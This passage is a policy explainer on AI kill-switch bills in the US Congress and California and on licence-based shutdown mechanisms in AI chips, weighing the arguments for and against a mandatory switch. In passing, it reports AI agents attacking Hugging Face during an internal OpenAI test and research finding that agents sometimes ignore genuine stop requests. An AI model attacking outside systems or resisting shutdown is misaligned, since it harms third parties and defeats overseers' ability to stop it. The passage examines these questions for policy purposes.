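The definitions in Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill could exclude the kind of incident that prompted it. In July, OpenAI's agents, using an unreleased model, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties. The revenue test might also exclude a new model, which has earned nothing in the previous year, unless officials treated it as a version of an older product.

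According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before new members took their seats in January. If Congress does not, the bill lapses and someone has to introduce it again.

### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. This avoids giving the government a new power, but a company would lose revenue by shutting down its model.

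On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary would not have to wait for an incident, so this power could cover a model still in testing.

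In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy under their control. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The prospects for legislation in Washington are uncertain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. In September, leaders of six large technology companies signed an accord with him that provides for internal and external safety audits, but it is voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees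 openings for bipartisan bills but expects divided government to leave their scope and timing unclear.

### Switches inside AI chips

An order to a company cannot stop a model that someone else is running on smuggled chips, but a licence check built into the chips could. Under Petrie's design, a chip stops producing useful results once it has used up the allowance from its last licence, so a smuggler would need new licences from the issuer to keep using it.

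Recent allegations show why export officials might want this. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. An export ban depends on customs officers and sellers catching a diversion before the chips disappear. With licences, officials could still act after discovering a diversion, if they knew which chips were involved.

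Nvidia objects to building kill switches and back doors into chips. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s that gave officials a way to read protected messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. Reber distinguished kill switches from features like remotely wiping a lost phone, which the phone's owner chooses and controls.

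The objection is strongest against a chip that obeys a remote "off" command, because one stolen key or one flaw in the circuit that checks commands could let an attacker disable data centres around the world. Software updates might not fix a flaw in the circuit. If chips relied on renewable licences instead, an attacker would have to block renewals until the chips' allowances ran out, or find a flaw that erased the allowances. Licences that last for days would give operators time to respond to blocked renewals but would not help against such a flaw.

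Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that another government can switch off. Less than a week before Reber's statement, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

Requiring several parties to sign each licence, as Petrie suggests, would not settle who has the final say. The signers might be the maker, the US government and the buyer's government. If all three must sign, either government can switch off the chips alone by refusing to sign. If two signatures are enough, neither can do so alone, but the maker and the buyer's government can keep the chips running against the US government's wishes, which defeats the purpose of an export control.

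### The case for a mandatory switch

Supporters can argue that a company deciding whether to stop its own model doesn't bear all the costs of continuing. Suppose a one-day stop would cost the company $50 million, while continuing carries a 1% chance of $20 billion in damage, an expected loss of $200 million. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss is $20 million, so it saves money by continuing even though stopping would be better overall. Competition can strengthen this incentive if customers would move to a rival during the stop.

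The company also has to build the switch before it needs one. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, as saying that no law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. In July, OpenAI had difficulty finding every copy of its own models, which suggests that developers may not be able to shut their models down without preparation.

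Anthropic's suspension in June gives supporters another argument. The government could already force models offline, but it had to use export law to do so. A law written for emergencies could require a response in proportion to the danger and provide a quick appeal. The AI Kill Switch Act does both to some extent. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer, though the order would stay in force during that time.

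### The case against it

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials were very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyberattack (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He thought misuse and unforeseen problems were far more likely. He also expected a mandate to create "a false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's standard and then stop competing to exceed it.

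The broad definition of an incident supports his concern about misuse. Biyani and colleagues found that agents sometimes ignore genuine stop requests, so a company that runs many agents could expect regular failures. Officials might classify some of these as covered incidents, which would give them grounds for an order almost every day. The order would have to be proportionate, but the department that issued it would be the first to judge whether it was. A government hostile to a company could exploit this.

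Paul objects that a mandate could reach far into the economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The thresholds in Lieu and Moran's bill would exempt nearly all such software from needing its own switch. But if the software relied on a covered model, it would stop working when the developer shut that model down. The bill does require officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and whether services could move to a backup or an earlier version.

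These objections apply more strongly to the government's power to order a stop than to a duty to build a working switch. Legislators could require companies to build the switch and test it regularly, while placing tighter limits on government orders, such as having an order expire after three days unless a court extends it. Thierer's "false baseline" would remain a risk, but a standard that required full shutdown tests would be harder to meet with paperwork alone.
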